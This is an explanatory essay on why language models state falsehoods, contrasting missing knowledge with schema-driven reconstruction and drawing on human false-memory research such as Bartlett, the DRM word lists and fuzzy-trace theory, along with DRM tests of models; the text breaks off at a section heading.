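# Missing knowledge or schema-driven reconstruction: why language models fabricate

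## What are the two explanations, and how could they be told apart?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. They produce many true statements, but also false ones, usually called hallucinations, in the same fluent and confident prose. One common explanation is that the model lacks the relevant fact. Another is that it puts an answer together from what is typical of similar cases, roughly as people do when they misremember something.

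*Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances* (2023) reprints a machine-written biography of the English motorcycle racer Freddie Frith in which he is born in London in 1929 and starts racing in 1951. Frith was actually born in Grimsby in 1909 and started racing in 1930.

On the knowledge-gap explanation, Frith is a minor figure whose origins the training text rarely or never mentions, so the model has no knowledge from which any prompt could elicit "Grimsby". It filled in a place and a year anyway because the sentence needed them.

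The reconstruction explanation concerns the content of the wrong answer. London is a safe guess for an English biography. The false dates are two decades off, but they still describe an ordinary career, with Frith starting at 22 rather than at about 21. A schema, which is general knowledge of what a kind of thing is usually like, seems to have filled in the details. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, suggest something close to this when they compare models to people who judge by whatever comes to mind most easily. They argue that models draw heavily on what the training data repeat often.

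Both explanations could be right about Frith. Missing knowledge would explain why the model didn't produce "Grimsby", and reconstruction would explain why it gave London rather than Leeds or Lagos. It is also possible that the model had stored "Grimsby" and would have produced it if the request had been worded differently. In that case, no knowledge was missing, but reconstruction might still explain London.

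### How a fact gets into an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. After "Freddie Frith was born in", place names get most of the probability. How much each name gets depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training.

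NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, attributes false output to this design, in which the model approximates the statistics of its training data and the result is sometimes accurate and sometimes not. That is true, but it doesn't explain why some answers are wrong, since the same procedure produces the right ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also doubt that word-by-word production is the cause, since human speakers produce one word at a time too.

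Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and gains most of its factual knowledge. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights on a much smaller set of examples to shape behaviour, such as answering questions or declining to.

After training, a fact in a model's answer can come from the weights or from the prompt, meaning all the text the model receives with the request, including any documents a search tool has added. The two explanations mainly concern facts that come from the weights. If the prompt contains Frith's birthplace and the model still answers London, the error comes from how the model used its input, not from a gap in the weights.

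### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is a false statement that a model outputs as fact, without expressing doubt. The answer "Possibly London, but I am not certain" about Frith would be a mistake but not a fabrication.

The research literature has used "hallucination" in several senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. Only later did it come to cover conflict with facts about the world. In the paper's example of the resulting confusion, a prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address. That answer is a hallucination if judged against the prompt but correct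 if judged against the world. Liu and colleagues want every study to specify the standard of truth it applies.

Definitions of hallucination also differ on whether errors expressed with doubt count. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm", which doesn't mention confidence. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% restricted the term to confident or plausible errors. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be distinguished, and four had done so in their own work. Published hallucination rates therefore often include hesitant errors. For instance, *HACK*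 (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) counts every answer that differs from the dataset's answer, however certain the model is.

Some writers would replace "hallucination" with "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false memories that a patient reports with no intention to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination is a perception and that language models perceive nothing. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that "confabulation" is kinder to people with mental illness, and that healthy people confabulate too. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds that human and model confabulation look alike in observable behaviour, since both fill gaps and tend towards coherence, but it finds no common mechanism.

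The bigger problem with "confabulation" is that its users disagree about what it means:

- For NIST it covers any false content that a system presents confidently.
- For Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, it is an error that is also arbitrary, so that it changes with the random seed. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, their model sometimes produced the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one.
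- For Kim and colleagues it is an error that survives every rewording and every resampling. The sotorasib answer would fall outside their category, because the right answer sometimes appears.

The last two senses are close to opposites, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Several definitions also include a cause. Smith and colleagues define confabulations as mistaken reconstructions, while in one of the definitions that Sui and colleagues collect, the model fills gaps in its information. "Fabrication" is neutral between the two explanations, as long as readers don't take it to imply an intention to deceive.

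### Three questions that run together

Arguments about fabrication often go wrong because a single false sentence raises three questions: why the model didn't produce the right answer, where the content of the wrong answer came from, and why the model asserted that content instead of abstaining (declining to answer or outputting "I don't know"). The knowledge gap is an answer to the first question and reconstruction is an answer to the second, but neither explains why the model didn't abstain.

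A model can miss the right answer because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but cannot reach it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate these cases. In their generous test for storage, they give the model the Wikipedia passage containing the fact, cut off just before the crucial name, and have it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They sample eight responses and count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable ones are correct. If the model does not produce an encoded fact when asked for it another way, that is a recall failure. For example, a model might correctly complete a passage about the band Oasis but fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

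One could also check the training data. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorts errors by whether the pretraining text contained the correct fact, an incorrect version of it, or neither. This is useful, but the presence of a fact in the text doesn't show that the model learned it, because a sentence can appear there without changing the weights enough for any prompt to recover it.

A schema is only one possible source of a wrong answer's content. The model may have learned a falsehood that somebody else wrote, which is the incorrect-version case in *HALoGEN*. Irrelevant text in the prompt can also affect the answer. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put an irrelevant sentence about the Honda Civic before a request for the original language of a work called *A Secret*, and the answer changed from French to Japanese. The new answer was still a language, as the question required. Among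 500 candidate answers that such sentences had pushed into a model's top three, 84.4% were of the kind the question called for.

Other fabrications look more like a schema at work. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The outputs included "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005) and "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). None of the three chatbots gave the correct title or year, but all three titles were plausible for a machine-learning theorist's thesis.

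In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues classify errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain. They describe errors of all four kinds, including confident errors about facts the model knows. Kim and colleagues show that what a model asserts can change while its knowledge stays the same. With plain instructions, 36% of the wrongly answered questions drew confident errors under every variant they tried. When they added an instruction variant inviting the model to output "I don't know" if uncertain, the share fell to 4%. Almost all the difference went to expressions of uncertainty, and the share of errors that some variant could correct hardly changed (62% before, 64% after). The drop slightly overstates the instruction's effect, because one expression of doubt under any variant was enough to move a question out of the confident group.

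### How one error can be both

The answers to the question about the missing fact and the question about content can combine in four ways, and a plausible example of each is not hard to find.

| | Wrong answer typical of its category | Wrong answer not typical of its category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Fact not stored** | Haruki Murakami as winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, from a model whose training text ends before the announcement | 15 June as the birthday of a computer scientist born in autumn |
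| **Fact stored** | The Pacific as the location of the Java Trench, from a model that elsewhere outputs "Indian Ocean" | "Pentagon" for a solid with five flat faces, from a model that elsewhere outputs "pentahedron" |

The Murakami answer is an illustration from Liu and colleagues, not a recorded output, but it shows how the two explanations can overlap. A model that finished training before the announcement has no information about Jon Fosse's win, so knowledge is certainly missing. Murakami is also the sort of author people expect to win. Missing knowledge and reconstruction are both present, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused the error.

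Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for his birthday only if it was known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nobody checked whether the model's weights contained the right date, but the variation in the answers suggests that it was missing. A schema for birthdays supplies the form of the answer, a day and a month, but hardly favours one date over another.

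Both examples in the bottom row come from *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* by Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), who counted a fact as known if the model produced it in six tries out of six. They then changed the prompt, in this case by adding an instruction to be entirely factual and precise, and the model no longer gave some of the known answers. The Pacific contains most of the world's deep trenches, so it is a natural default. A pentagon is a flat figure, not a solid, and that answer probably came from the word "five" or from the similar name.

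Someone with some idea of what is typical can tell which column an answer belongs in from the answer alone, but not which row. Frith's London belongs in the left column, and its row depends on what the same model produces under other prompts.

### What each explanation predicts

If an error is purely a matter of a missing fact, then:

- No rewording, instruction or resampling brings out the right answer, and nor does the passage in which the fact originally appeared.
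- Supplying the fact from outside repairs the error.

If reconstruction is at work, then:

- Wrong answers are typical of their category more often than chance would make them.
- Errors become more frequent as the model holds more facts of the same kind, and holds them more strongly.
- This happens even when the model has stored the right fact.

Some theory supports the prediction about the number of similar facts. In an associative memory, a mathematical model of recall, each stored item is a low point in a landscape, and remembering means moving downhill to the nearest one. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes how neighbouring items can interfere and create a new low point between them that resembles the stored items but matches none of them. This does not show whether language models behave the same way.

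All of these tests are imperfect. No one can try every rewording, so the number of facts for which no right answer is found is only an upper limit on the number of gaps. Kim and colleagues found that their labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases, which suggests that adding more would change little. But a fact could fail with every paraphrase and still pass the original-passage test of Calderon and colleagues.

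A right answer also doesn't prove that the model stored the fact. If a model uses a schema that gives London for every English racer, it will be right about the racers who are from London. Calderon and colleagues exclude easily guessable facts for this reason.

Testing which errors can be corrected is informative, but the results are hard to interpret. Simhi and colleagues put an instruction to be factual before the prompt, which corrected between 9% and 51% of errors on known facts, depending on the model and setting, but only between 0.8% and 3.2% on unknown facts. The gap explanation predicts this difference, but some of it comes from how the facts were selected. Facts were classed as known because the model had already produced them under a more favorable prompt.

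If missing knowledge were the only cause of fabrication, outside information should have helped more than it has. In tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that bring in external knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged. Something besides missing knowledge might be sustaining those errors. The researchers favour a more mundane explanation, that the added material often did not contain the missing fact. A fair test has to ensure that the material contains that fact.

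"Typical of the category" is also ambiguous, because every answer belongs to several categories. If a model cannot produce the name of a Japanese scientist, a default based on the training text as a whole might be an English name, while one based on the question would be Japanese. *NameBERT* (2026) examined 1,041 questions whose answers are people's names, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o got 33.6% right. The apparent nationalities of its wrong names were distributed much like those of the right ones. This favours the narrower category, although the overall distributions can match even when the nationalities of individual answers do not.

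Both explanations predict that models will make more errors about rare facts than about famous ones, although people often take this pattern as proof of missing knowledge. The training text may mention a rare fact too seldom for the model to learn it, or the fact may leave a faint record among many stronger ones of the same kind, so that the model gives the typical answer instead. Calderon and colleagues found that, in the leading models they tested, rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be encoded than popular ones, while the difference in recall was often above 25 points. This weakens the case for missing knowledge, at least for facts from Wikipedia, but it doesn't establish reconstruction, because a recall failure doesn't show where the wrong answer came from. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to hold the frequency of a fact constant and vary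 the similar facts around it, for example by training two models equally often on Frith's birthplace and including many more racers from London in one model's training text.

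## How do people come to remember things that did not happen?

The reconstruction explanation comes from the study of human memory and goes back to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In experiments he published in 1932, British students read a Native American folktale called "The War of the Ghosts" and retold it repeatedly over time. They left out material, and what remained drifted towards British ideas of how a story should go. Bartlett concluded that people often fill in missing elements as they remember, rather than playing back a stored record, and that this causes many of their errors.

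The evidence for this was weak for a long time. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, point out that Bartlett printed sample retellings but no totals, and that nobody had reproduced his result by having the same people retell the story repeatedly. One attempt found that recall improved over repeated tests when the delays were short. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, succeeded by following the original procedure closely. They tested people 15 minutes after reading, again after a week, and after six months if they could still reach them. People forgot more of the story over time, and a growing proportion of what they recalled was distorted. At the long delays they also added statements that were not in the story.

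This doesn't make memory unreliable in general. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) notes that Bartlett also recorded cases of impressively detailed and accurate recall, and tried to explain them with the same theory. An account of reconstruction has to explain correct memories as well as false ones.

In 1981, William Brewer and James Treyens ran an experiment in which participants waited briefly in a university office, then went to another room, where they were unexpectedly asked to recall what the office contained. It held mostly typical office items, but the experimenters had left out the books and added a skull and a toy top. Hockenbury reports in *False Memories of a Psychology Professor's Office* that many participants remembered books, a filing cabinet, a telephone, a lamp or a coffee cup, none of which was there.

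A presentation on the experiment, *role of schemata in memory for places*, reports that participants recalled 88 different objects. Of these, 62 had been in the room, 7 were parts of the room itself, and 19 were inferred. So about a fifth of the different objects recalled had not been in the room. The share of false statements could have been much lower, because these totals count each object once, whether one person or everyone mentioned it.

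Schemas can also change how people remember the details of things they really saw. In *out of place out of mind*, participants studied room scenes with objects in odd places, such as a pan on a stool in a kitchen. They were good at remembering that these objects had been present, and better than they were with objects in their usual places. But when they had to put the objects back, they tended to move them to more usual places. They remembered the pan but not the stool, and used their knowledge of kitchens to place the pan on a stove.

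### A list with one word missing

Roediger and McDermott showed that people can reconstruct even a list of words. Most researchers after Bartlett had used stories, sentences, slides or films. They assumed that only material with a meaningful structure would invite reconstruction, and that people would recall a list of words by rote or not at all. Roediger and McDermott used a method that James Deese had published in 1959 and almost everyone had overlooked. Psychologists now call it the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) procedure.

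The experimenter starts with a word that the participants will not hear, called the critical lure. If the lure is "sleep", the experimenter looks up the words people most often associate with it and reads those aloud: bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, and so on, down to yawn and drowsy. The participants then try to recall the list.

In the first experiment, 36 students at Rice University heard six lists of 12 words, at about one word every second and a half. After each list they had two and a half minutes to write down what they remembered, and were told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard, but also wrote down the lure for 40% of the lists. Other wrong words turned up on only 14% of the lists, so the students weren't guessing wildly. However, the lists were among Deese's most effective, and an arbitrary list of related words would produce the lure less often.

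The students then took a recognition test, rating each word on a scale from "sure it was new" to "sure it was old". They called 86% of the studied words and 84% of the lures old, compared with 21% of new words weakly related to the lists and 2% of unrelated words. They were sure that 75% of the studied words and 58% of the lures were old.

By then, though, many students had already written the lures down, which could have made them familiar. So in the second experiment, another 30 students heard 16 lists of 15 words, and after half of the lists they did arithmetic instead of recalling the words. The recognition test also included words and lures from eight lists they had never heard.

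| Measure | Words on the lists | Lures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled, first experiment | 65% | 40% |
| Recalled, second experiment | 62% | 55% |
| Recognised, first experiment | 86% | 84% |
| Recognised, second experiment, after recall | 79% | 81% |
| Recognised, second experiment, after arithmetic | 65% | 72% |
| Recognised, second experiment, list never heard | 11% | 16% |

Recalling a list increased false recognition of the lures, but even without recall, false recognition was just as high relative to recognition of the studied words. The last row rules out the explanation that people say "yes" to words like "sleep" even when they haven't studied the related list. They have a slight tendency to do so, but the rate is far below 72%.

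For each word they recognised, the students also said whether they remembered hearing it or only knew that it had been on the list. "Remember" meant that they could relive the moment, for instance by recalling something about the speaker's voice or the word that came next. Roediger and McDermott expected students to answer "know" for the lures, because people in earlier studies had mostly done so for words they falsely recognised. But after recalling the lists, students claimed to remember 72% of the lures they recognised, the same share as for real words. After doing arithmetic instead, they claimed to remember 53% of the lures they recognised and 63% of the real words.

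Researchers can predict quite well which lists will have this effect. Deese had asked a separate group of people what each list word brought to mind, and measured how often they answered with the lure. This correlated at .87 with how often the lure turned up in recall. A list that Deese built around "butterfly" produced no false recall, because its words seldom bring "butterfly" to mind, even though "butterfly" brings them to mind. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists, all designed to produce false memories, and still found large differences. The most effective lists misled 60% or more of the participants.

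The number of related words also matters. Roediger and McDermott cite an experiment by Douglas Hintzman in which false recognition of an absent member of a category rose from about 8% when the list contained no other members to about 35% when it contained five. The reconstruction explanation predicts this pattern, because the extra words gave people more reason to think the absent word had been there without removing any information about it.

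### Two traces of the same experience

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory in the 1990s, partly to explain errors like these. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* (Liu and Brainerd, 2026) describes a version in which people store two records of an experience in parallel and can retrieve one without the other. The verbatim trace holds surface detail, such as the exact word, its spelling and where it appeared. The gist trace holds the meaning. Someone who reads "pine, oak, willow" has verbatim traces of those three words and a gist trace something like "some names of trees".

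Suppose this person now sees "maple" and has to decide whether it was on the list. The theory allows for four possibilities, in this order:

1. "Maple" brings back verbatim traces of the real words. The person remembers reading pine, oak and willow, and rejects maple. This is recollection rejection, and it happens with probability $R$.
2. If that fails, the gist may be strong enough to create a vivid illusion of having read "maple". This is phantom recollection, with probability $P$.
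3. If that fails too, a weaker gist may make "maple" feel familiar enough to accept, with probability $S$. Stahl and Klauer (2008) call this kind of response a similarity judgement.
4. If nothing comes back at all, the person guesses "yes" with probability $b$.

A word's close resemblance to a studied word can therefore either cause a false memory or prevent one. *False memory for orthographically versus semantically similar words in adolescents with dyslexia* gives the example of a person who has studied "sea". They may accept "ocean" as a word they studied because the two share a meaning, or they may reject it because it reminds them that the exact word they saw was "sea".

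The probability that someone accepts a related but unpresented word is the sum of the three routes to "yes":

$$p = (1-R)P + (1-R)(1-P)S + (1-R)(1-P)(1-S)b$$

With the invented values $R = 0.3$, $P = 0.4$, $S = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, phantom recollection contributes 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, familiarity contributes 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, and guessing contributes 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.021. The total is about 0.51, so a person with these values accepts the word about half the time, and more than half of those acceptances come with a vivid memory of something that didn't happen.

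Every term contains the factor $(1-R)$, the probability that the person fails to retrieve the record that would have exposed the error. If $R$ were 1, there would be no false memories of this kind, however strong the gist. If $P$ and $S$ were 0, only guesses would remain. So within the theory, every error apart from a guess requires both missing information and reconstruction. The missing information may still be in memory, because $R$ measures only whether the person retrieves the verbatim trace at the moment of the test.

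Experimenters can't observe these probabilities directly, so they estimate them by giving different groups different instructions about the same kinds of words. The first group is told to accept only words that were on the list, the second only new words that resemble those on the list, and the third both kinds. A person who experiences recollection rejection with "maple" will say "no" under the first instruction and "yes" under the third. If people guess equally often in all groups, the third group's acceptance rate minus the first group's equals $R$. With the values above, the third group would accept 81% of the related words and the first group 51%, a difference of 0.3. The second group would accept 53%, which is 0.28 less than the third. This difference equals $(1-R)P$, so $P = 0.4$.

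A model with this many adjustable parameters might fit almost anything. This is a real problem for the simplified version that Stahl and Klauer proposed, in which one group sorts every test word into old, similar or novel. Its basic form has six parameters and only six independent numbers to fit them to, so a good fit alone means little. A more informative test is whether the parameters respond separately to changes that should affect only one of them, and on the whole they do. In Stahl and Klauer's own tests, showing a word repeatedly raised the verbatim parameter for old words but neither gist parameter, while adding members to a category raised both gist parameters. Liu and Brainerd reviewed 26 articles with 176 experimental conditions and concluded that the simplified method does separate the two kinds of memory, although its test format makes recollection rejection harder.

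### Why false memories can outlast true ones

People lose access to verbatim traces faster than to gist traces, so they can become more likely to accept a lure as time passes. In the example with invented numbers, suppose that after some days $R$ has dropped from 0.3 to 0.05, while the gist has faded only a little, with $P$ at 0.35 and $S$ at 0.45. The probability of accepting the lure rises from 0.51 to 0.64, even though every kind of memory has weakened.

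For words that were on the list, the theory replaces recollection rejection with the chance of remembering the word itself. If that chance falls from 0.6 to 0.2, with the same fading gist and guessing rate to fall back on, correct acceptance falls from 0.82 to 0.60. (This ignores a minor complication, which is that an old word sometimes calls up the memory of a different old word.) False acceptance therefore starts well below correct acceptance and ends slightly above it.

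Real data show much the same thing. *An Output-Bound Perspective on False Memories* (Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith, 2011) reviews several DRM studies in which correct recall declined with time while false recall of the lure stayed high or even increased. Repeated testing also tended to increase false recall but left correct recall roughly unchanged. *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory*, published in June 2026, reports opposite effects of delay on true and false recognition over short-term intervals too. In *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?*, the three experiments with children aged 5 and 8 gave results consistent with the theory's prediction that a false memory can, under some conditions, be less likely to be forgotten than a true one.

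This also happens without words. In a study by Michael Posner and Steven Keele, which Roediger and McDermott also discuss, people saw dot patterns that were all distortions of one original. They later "recognised" the original, which they had never seen, and over a week their recognition of it declined less than that of the patterns they had seen.

### Why children make fewer of these errors

Children have fewer false memories than adults for DRM lists, even though their memory is worse in most ways. Researchers call this developmental reversal, and fuzzy-trace theory predicted it. A six-year-old who hears "bed, rest, tired, dream" knows all the words but is less likely than an adult to connect them into a common theme. A child who misses the theme stores little of the gist that would make "sleep" seem familiar.

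Brainerd, Forrest and colleagues (2006) studied the trend in children aged 6 to 14, with and without learning disabilities. They propose that younger children and children with learning disabilities connect meaning across the words of a list differently from older and non-disabled children. If so, these groups should lack several effects that are well established in adults, as well as differing in their overall level of false memory.

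Memory for surface detail also improves during childhood, which by itself should reduce false memories. The reversal happens only if the growth of gist outweighs this improvement, and under the formula, it can. Suppose a young child has a low chance of recollection rejection ($R = 0.1$) but also a weak gist ($P = 0.1$ and $S = 0.2$), with guessing still at 0.1. The child accepts the lure with a probability of 0.32. The adult in the first example accepts it with a probability of 0.51, despite being three times as likely to reject it by recollection.

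The adult makes this error because they know more about the words than the child does, which is hard to explain if false memories are simply a sign of not knowing enough. But the adult's extra knowledge is general knowledge about beds and tiredness, which doesn't tell them whether they heard the word "sleep" a few minutes ago. Errors of this kind can become more common when general knowledge grows and memory for particular events doesn't improve as much.

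### One process or two?

The main rival to fuzzy-trace theory is activation-monitoring theory, which explains the DRM results without separate verbatim and gist traces. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* describes memory, on this view, as a network of concepts joined by stronger or weaker links. Hearing "bed" activates that concept, and activation spreads along the links, most strongly to close associates. "Sleep" gets some from "bed", some more from "rest", and so on through the list, until it may be as active as the words the person heard. Monitoring happens mainly at the test, when the person has to work out whether "sleep" is on their mind because somebody said it or because the other words suggested it. They produce a false memory when they wrongly decide that somebody said it.

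The theory has a good deal going for it. It explains Deese's correlation of .87 directly, since activation has to travel from the list words to the lure and not the other way. It also explains why longer lists of related words produce more errors. Later experiments found that warning people about the illusion before they heard the lists reduced it, but that a warning given only before the recall test had no effect. That fits a process that does much of its work while people are listening. One of Roediger and McDermott's students worked out for herself that the lists seemed designed to make her think of an absent word, and she was the only one who never wrote down a lure. (They replaced her results with those of another student.)

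Activation-monitoring theory explains the effects of delay less readily. Leftover activation ought to fade, and it's not clear why it should fade more slowly than memory for the words that caused it. A defender could reply that a person who thought of "sleep" during the list has a real memory of thinking of it, but gradually forgets where that memory came from. The two theories are also compatible, and associations may be the main influence during the list, with gist becoming more important later.

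Neither spreading activation nor familiarity explains very well why people claim to remember the speaker saying "sleep". Roediger and McDermott favour the idea that the word comes to mind quickly and is easy to imagine in the speaker's voice, and people mistake this ease for a memory. Fuzzy-trace theory treats phantom recollection as a separate process with its own parameter. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites the high rates of "remember" answers for lures as evidence for this process.

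*A Single Dimension of Memory Strength Underlies Semantic and Phonological False Memories*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2026, casts doubt on whether a separate process is necessary. It reports tests of 227 students at an Australian university on lists whose words were related to the lure either by meaning or by sound. Earlier researchers had found that lures related by meaning attract more false "remember" answers and lures related by sound attract more false "know" answers. They had argued, partly for this reason, that different processes must be involved. The new study found the same difference, but a model with only one quantity, the strength of the memory signal, fitted the data almost perfectly.

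A single quantity, strength, can produce opposite results for the two answers, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that people call a word old if its strength is above 1.0, and say they "remember" it rather than just "know" it if the strength is above 1.8. Strength varies from word to word and person to person on a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. If lures related by meaning have an average strength of 2.0, people will "remember" 58% of them and "know" 26%. If lures related by sound average 1.2, people will "remember" 27% and "know" 31%. The weaker lures get fewer "remember" answers and more "know" answers, even though the two kinds of lure differ only in strength.

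The study supported this with a test that doesn't assume a normal curve. If there is only one dimension, the rate of false "remember" answers should rise steadily with the overall rate of false recognition, whichever kind of list a lure comes from, and the results showed this pattern.

This result casts doubt on treating phantom recollection and familiarity as different processes, since a "vivid" memory may just be a strong one. It has less bearing on recollection rejection, because comparing "remember" and "know" answers doesn't measure how people reject a lure. It also doesn't explain why true and false memories change in opposite directions over time. In an abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, other researchers argue for three processes (false recollection, false familiarity and recollection rejection) to unite the results of the DRM procedure with those of two other memory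 tests. But if memories differ only in strength, people have no separate inner sign by which to tell a strong false memory from a true one.

### Associations are not quite schemas

The DRM lists and the office without books both lead people to report things that would have fitted in. Roediger and McDermott think the two cases are fairly similar, because their lists had a coherent theme, with "sleep" as a kind of prototype, and so arguably encouraged people to use a schema.

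There are reasons to distinguish schemas from the themes of word lists, though. A schema is knowledge about how things fit together, such as that an office has a desk and books, or that a pan goes on a stove. The list "bed, rest, tired" has a theme but no such structure. A theme also doesn't seem to be enough to cause false memories, since Deese's "butterfly" list had one and produced no errors. The direction of the associations mattered more.

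An older experiment by John Bransford and Jeffery Franks produced false memories that association can't easily explain. Participants read sentences such as "The rock rolled down the mountain and crushed the hut" and "The hut was tiny". Later they confidently recognised "The rock rolled down the mountain and crushed the tiny hut", which they had never read. They had seen every word of it, so the false memory didn't require activating an absent word. They had combined the separate sentences into one scene. The pan on the stool is less clear-cut, because "pan" also brings "stove" to mind, so either a schema or an association could have changed where people remembered it.

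Performance on DRM lists is also a poor predictor of other kinds of false memory. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* reports only very weak correlations between DRM errors, memories of entirely invented events, and errors people make after receiving misleading information about something they saw. Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, likewise finds that fuzzy-trace theory helps explain false recognition of related words but is less useful for explaining the effects of misinformation.

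The distinction also matters for language models' errors. Giving London as Freddie Frith's birthplace resembles falsely remembering books in the office, while calling a solid with five faces a "pentagon" looks more like falsely remembering a DRM lure.

### The price of saving space

Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) argue that these errors don't mean memory is badly designed. Most offices contain books, so a person who relies on general knowledge to recall whether an office had books will usually be right. Brewer and Treyens's participants were wrong because the experimenters had manipulated the room.

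Suppose 95 out of 100 offices contain books. A memory that stores nothing about books and always fills them in will be right about 95 of the offices and wrong about five. A psychologist who wants to demonstrate false memory will pick one of those five, so the experiment shows how people misremember but not how often they would do so in ordinary life.

Nagy, Török and Orbán (2018), in *Semantic Compression of Episodic Memories*, turn this argument into a formal theory, using the mathematics of lossy compression, the kind that makes a digital photograph smaller by throwing away some of its detail. A compressed record has a size, which engineers call its rate, and a distortion, which is the average cost of the differences between the original and what one gets back. The less space one uses, the more distortion one has to accept. The best method for a given balance between the two minimises

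$$\text{distortion} + \beta \times \text{rate}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that space is more precious.

The mathematics doesn't specify which differences matter. For a photograph, engineers often compare the images point by point. Nagy and colleagues propose that the measure for human memory comes from general knowledge of the world. On their account, a person uses this knowledge to interpret an experience by its important features (an office, small, untidy), stores the interpretation, and later generates the scene from it. The person fills in whatever the interpretation left out with what is most likely. Likewise, if a person remembers the word list only as something like "words to do with sleep", then "sleep" is an excellent guess.

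The theory also explains some findings unrelated to false memory. Chess experts are much better than beginners at reconstructing positions from real games, but their advantage shrinks when the pieces are placed at random, because their knowledge of chess no longer helps them compress the position. People are worse at telling apart two recordings with the same sound texture when the recordings are longer, even though longer recordings contain more information. We would expect this if people store a summary of the texture, since the summaries of two long recordings will be nearly the same.

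Nagy and colleagues did not simulate the DRM procedure, so for word lists the theory is supported only by argument, but they did test it on drawings. In a classic 1932 experiment, people saw ambiguous sketches with labels, and their later drawings from memory were biased towards the labelled object. The same shape might be labelled as eyeglasses for one group and a dumbbell for another. Nagy and colleagues trained a neural network to compress and regenerate sketches, using 75,000 drawings from each category. The drawings came from an online game that gave people 20 seconds to draw an object, so many were unfinished and most were stereotyped, which makes them a narrow sample of what people can draw. With plenty of space, the network kept the peculiarities of each sketch. As space shrank, its output depended more on what it had learned about how such objects usually look and less on the particular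 sketch.

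## Do language models fail the same false-memory tests as people?

Researchers have given the DRM word lists to language models and other programs that store and search text. Some systems accept more than half of the critical lures, while others accept none. Most of this variation is explained by what each system had available when it answered.

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists, 120 words in all, in a prompt and told it to act as a participant in a memory experiment. The model then labelled test words as old or new, in one condition after solving some maths problems. It labelled every word from the lists as old, with or without the maths. It also labelled 11.4% of the lures as old, compared with 5.3% of other words that were not on the lists.

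Cao and colleagues count this as a human-like DRM effect. It goes in the same direction as the effect in people, but its size is very different. Roediger and McDermott's students accepted most of the lures and missed some of the real words. Two smaller open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, rejected every lure when given the same prompt as GPT-4.1.

Larger models also resisted the lures in a test with 12 lists and 168 test words. De Langis, Park and colleagues included this test in a 2025 version of their work but left it out of the version published as *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026).

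In *The Price of Meaning*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of system on 24 DRM lists. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, one list at a time and asked whether a particular word was in it. The model never accepted a lure (a related word that wasn't on the list), while a database that searches by similarity of meaning accepted 58.3% of the lures.

| System | What it had to go on | Lures accepted |
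| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Eight lists in the prompt | 11.4% |
| Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B | Eight lists in the prompt | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One list in the prompt | 0% |
| Embedding database | Similarity of meaning | 58.3% |
| Graph memory | Links between similar items | 20.8% |
| Keyword search | Exact words | 0% |
| Students, after arithmetic | Memory of hearing the lists | 72% |

### An open-book exam

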